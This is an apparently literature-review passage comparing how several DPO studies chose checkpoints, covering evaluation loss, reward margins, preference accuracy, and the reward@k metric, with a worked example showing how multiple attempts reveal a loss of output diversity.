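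In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), evaluation loss was also a poor guide to DPO. Higher losses went with better win rates, so stopping at the lowest loss selected a worse checkpoint. This rules out relying on the loss alone, but developers can still monitor the quality of generated text by sampling from saved checkpoints. The paper therefore goes too far when it concludes that early stopping is not an option because developers cannot monitor that quality during training.

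*Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation* (2025) did the opposite. It tracked the chosen reward, rejected reward, margin and accuracy during on-policy DPO, then selected the checkpoint with the largest margin, aiming to catch the model before its answers lost diversity. This is easier to defend with newly generated pairs than with a fixed dataset, because a model that gives nearly the same answer every time can't produce pairs with large margins. Measuring diversity directly would still be safer.

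Afanasyev and Iov used no early stopping. They evaluated every 1,000 steps but ran their benchmarks on the checkpoints from the end of training.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* reports chosen rewards, rejected rewards and margins for each checkpoint and training run. At the first checkpoint of one run, the chosen log-ratio was −0.044 and the rejected log-ratio was −2.087, so the whole margin came from the fall in the rejected log-ratio. Three checkpoints are named margin1, margin3 and margin5, which suggests that the researchers saved them when the margin reached those values. Saving checkpoints this way makes it easy to compare methods at equal margins.

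*Thomson* (2026), a developer's technical report, describes a model that went through two DPO stages before reinforcement learning. The developers tracked the DPO and SFT losses, preference accuracy and the margin, and took the rise in accuracy and margin as evidence of effective preference learning. They also measured reward@k, the best reward among $k$ attempts, on held-out tasks whose prompts they had not used in DPO or in choosing its data. The final DPO checkpoint scored higher than the starting model at every $k$ they tried.

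Testing several values of $k$ can reveal a loss of diversity that an average score does not show. Suppose one model always solves 60% of tasks and never solves the rest, while another has a 40% chance of solving any task on each attempt. With one attempt per task, the first model solves 60% and the second 40%. With eight attempts, the first still solves 60% but the second solves 98%, so reinforcement learning has successful answers to learn from on far more tasks.
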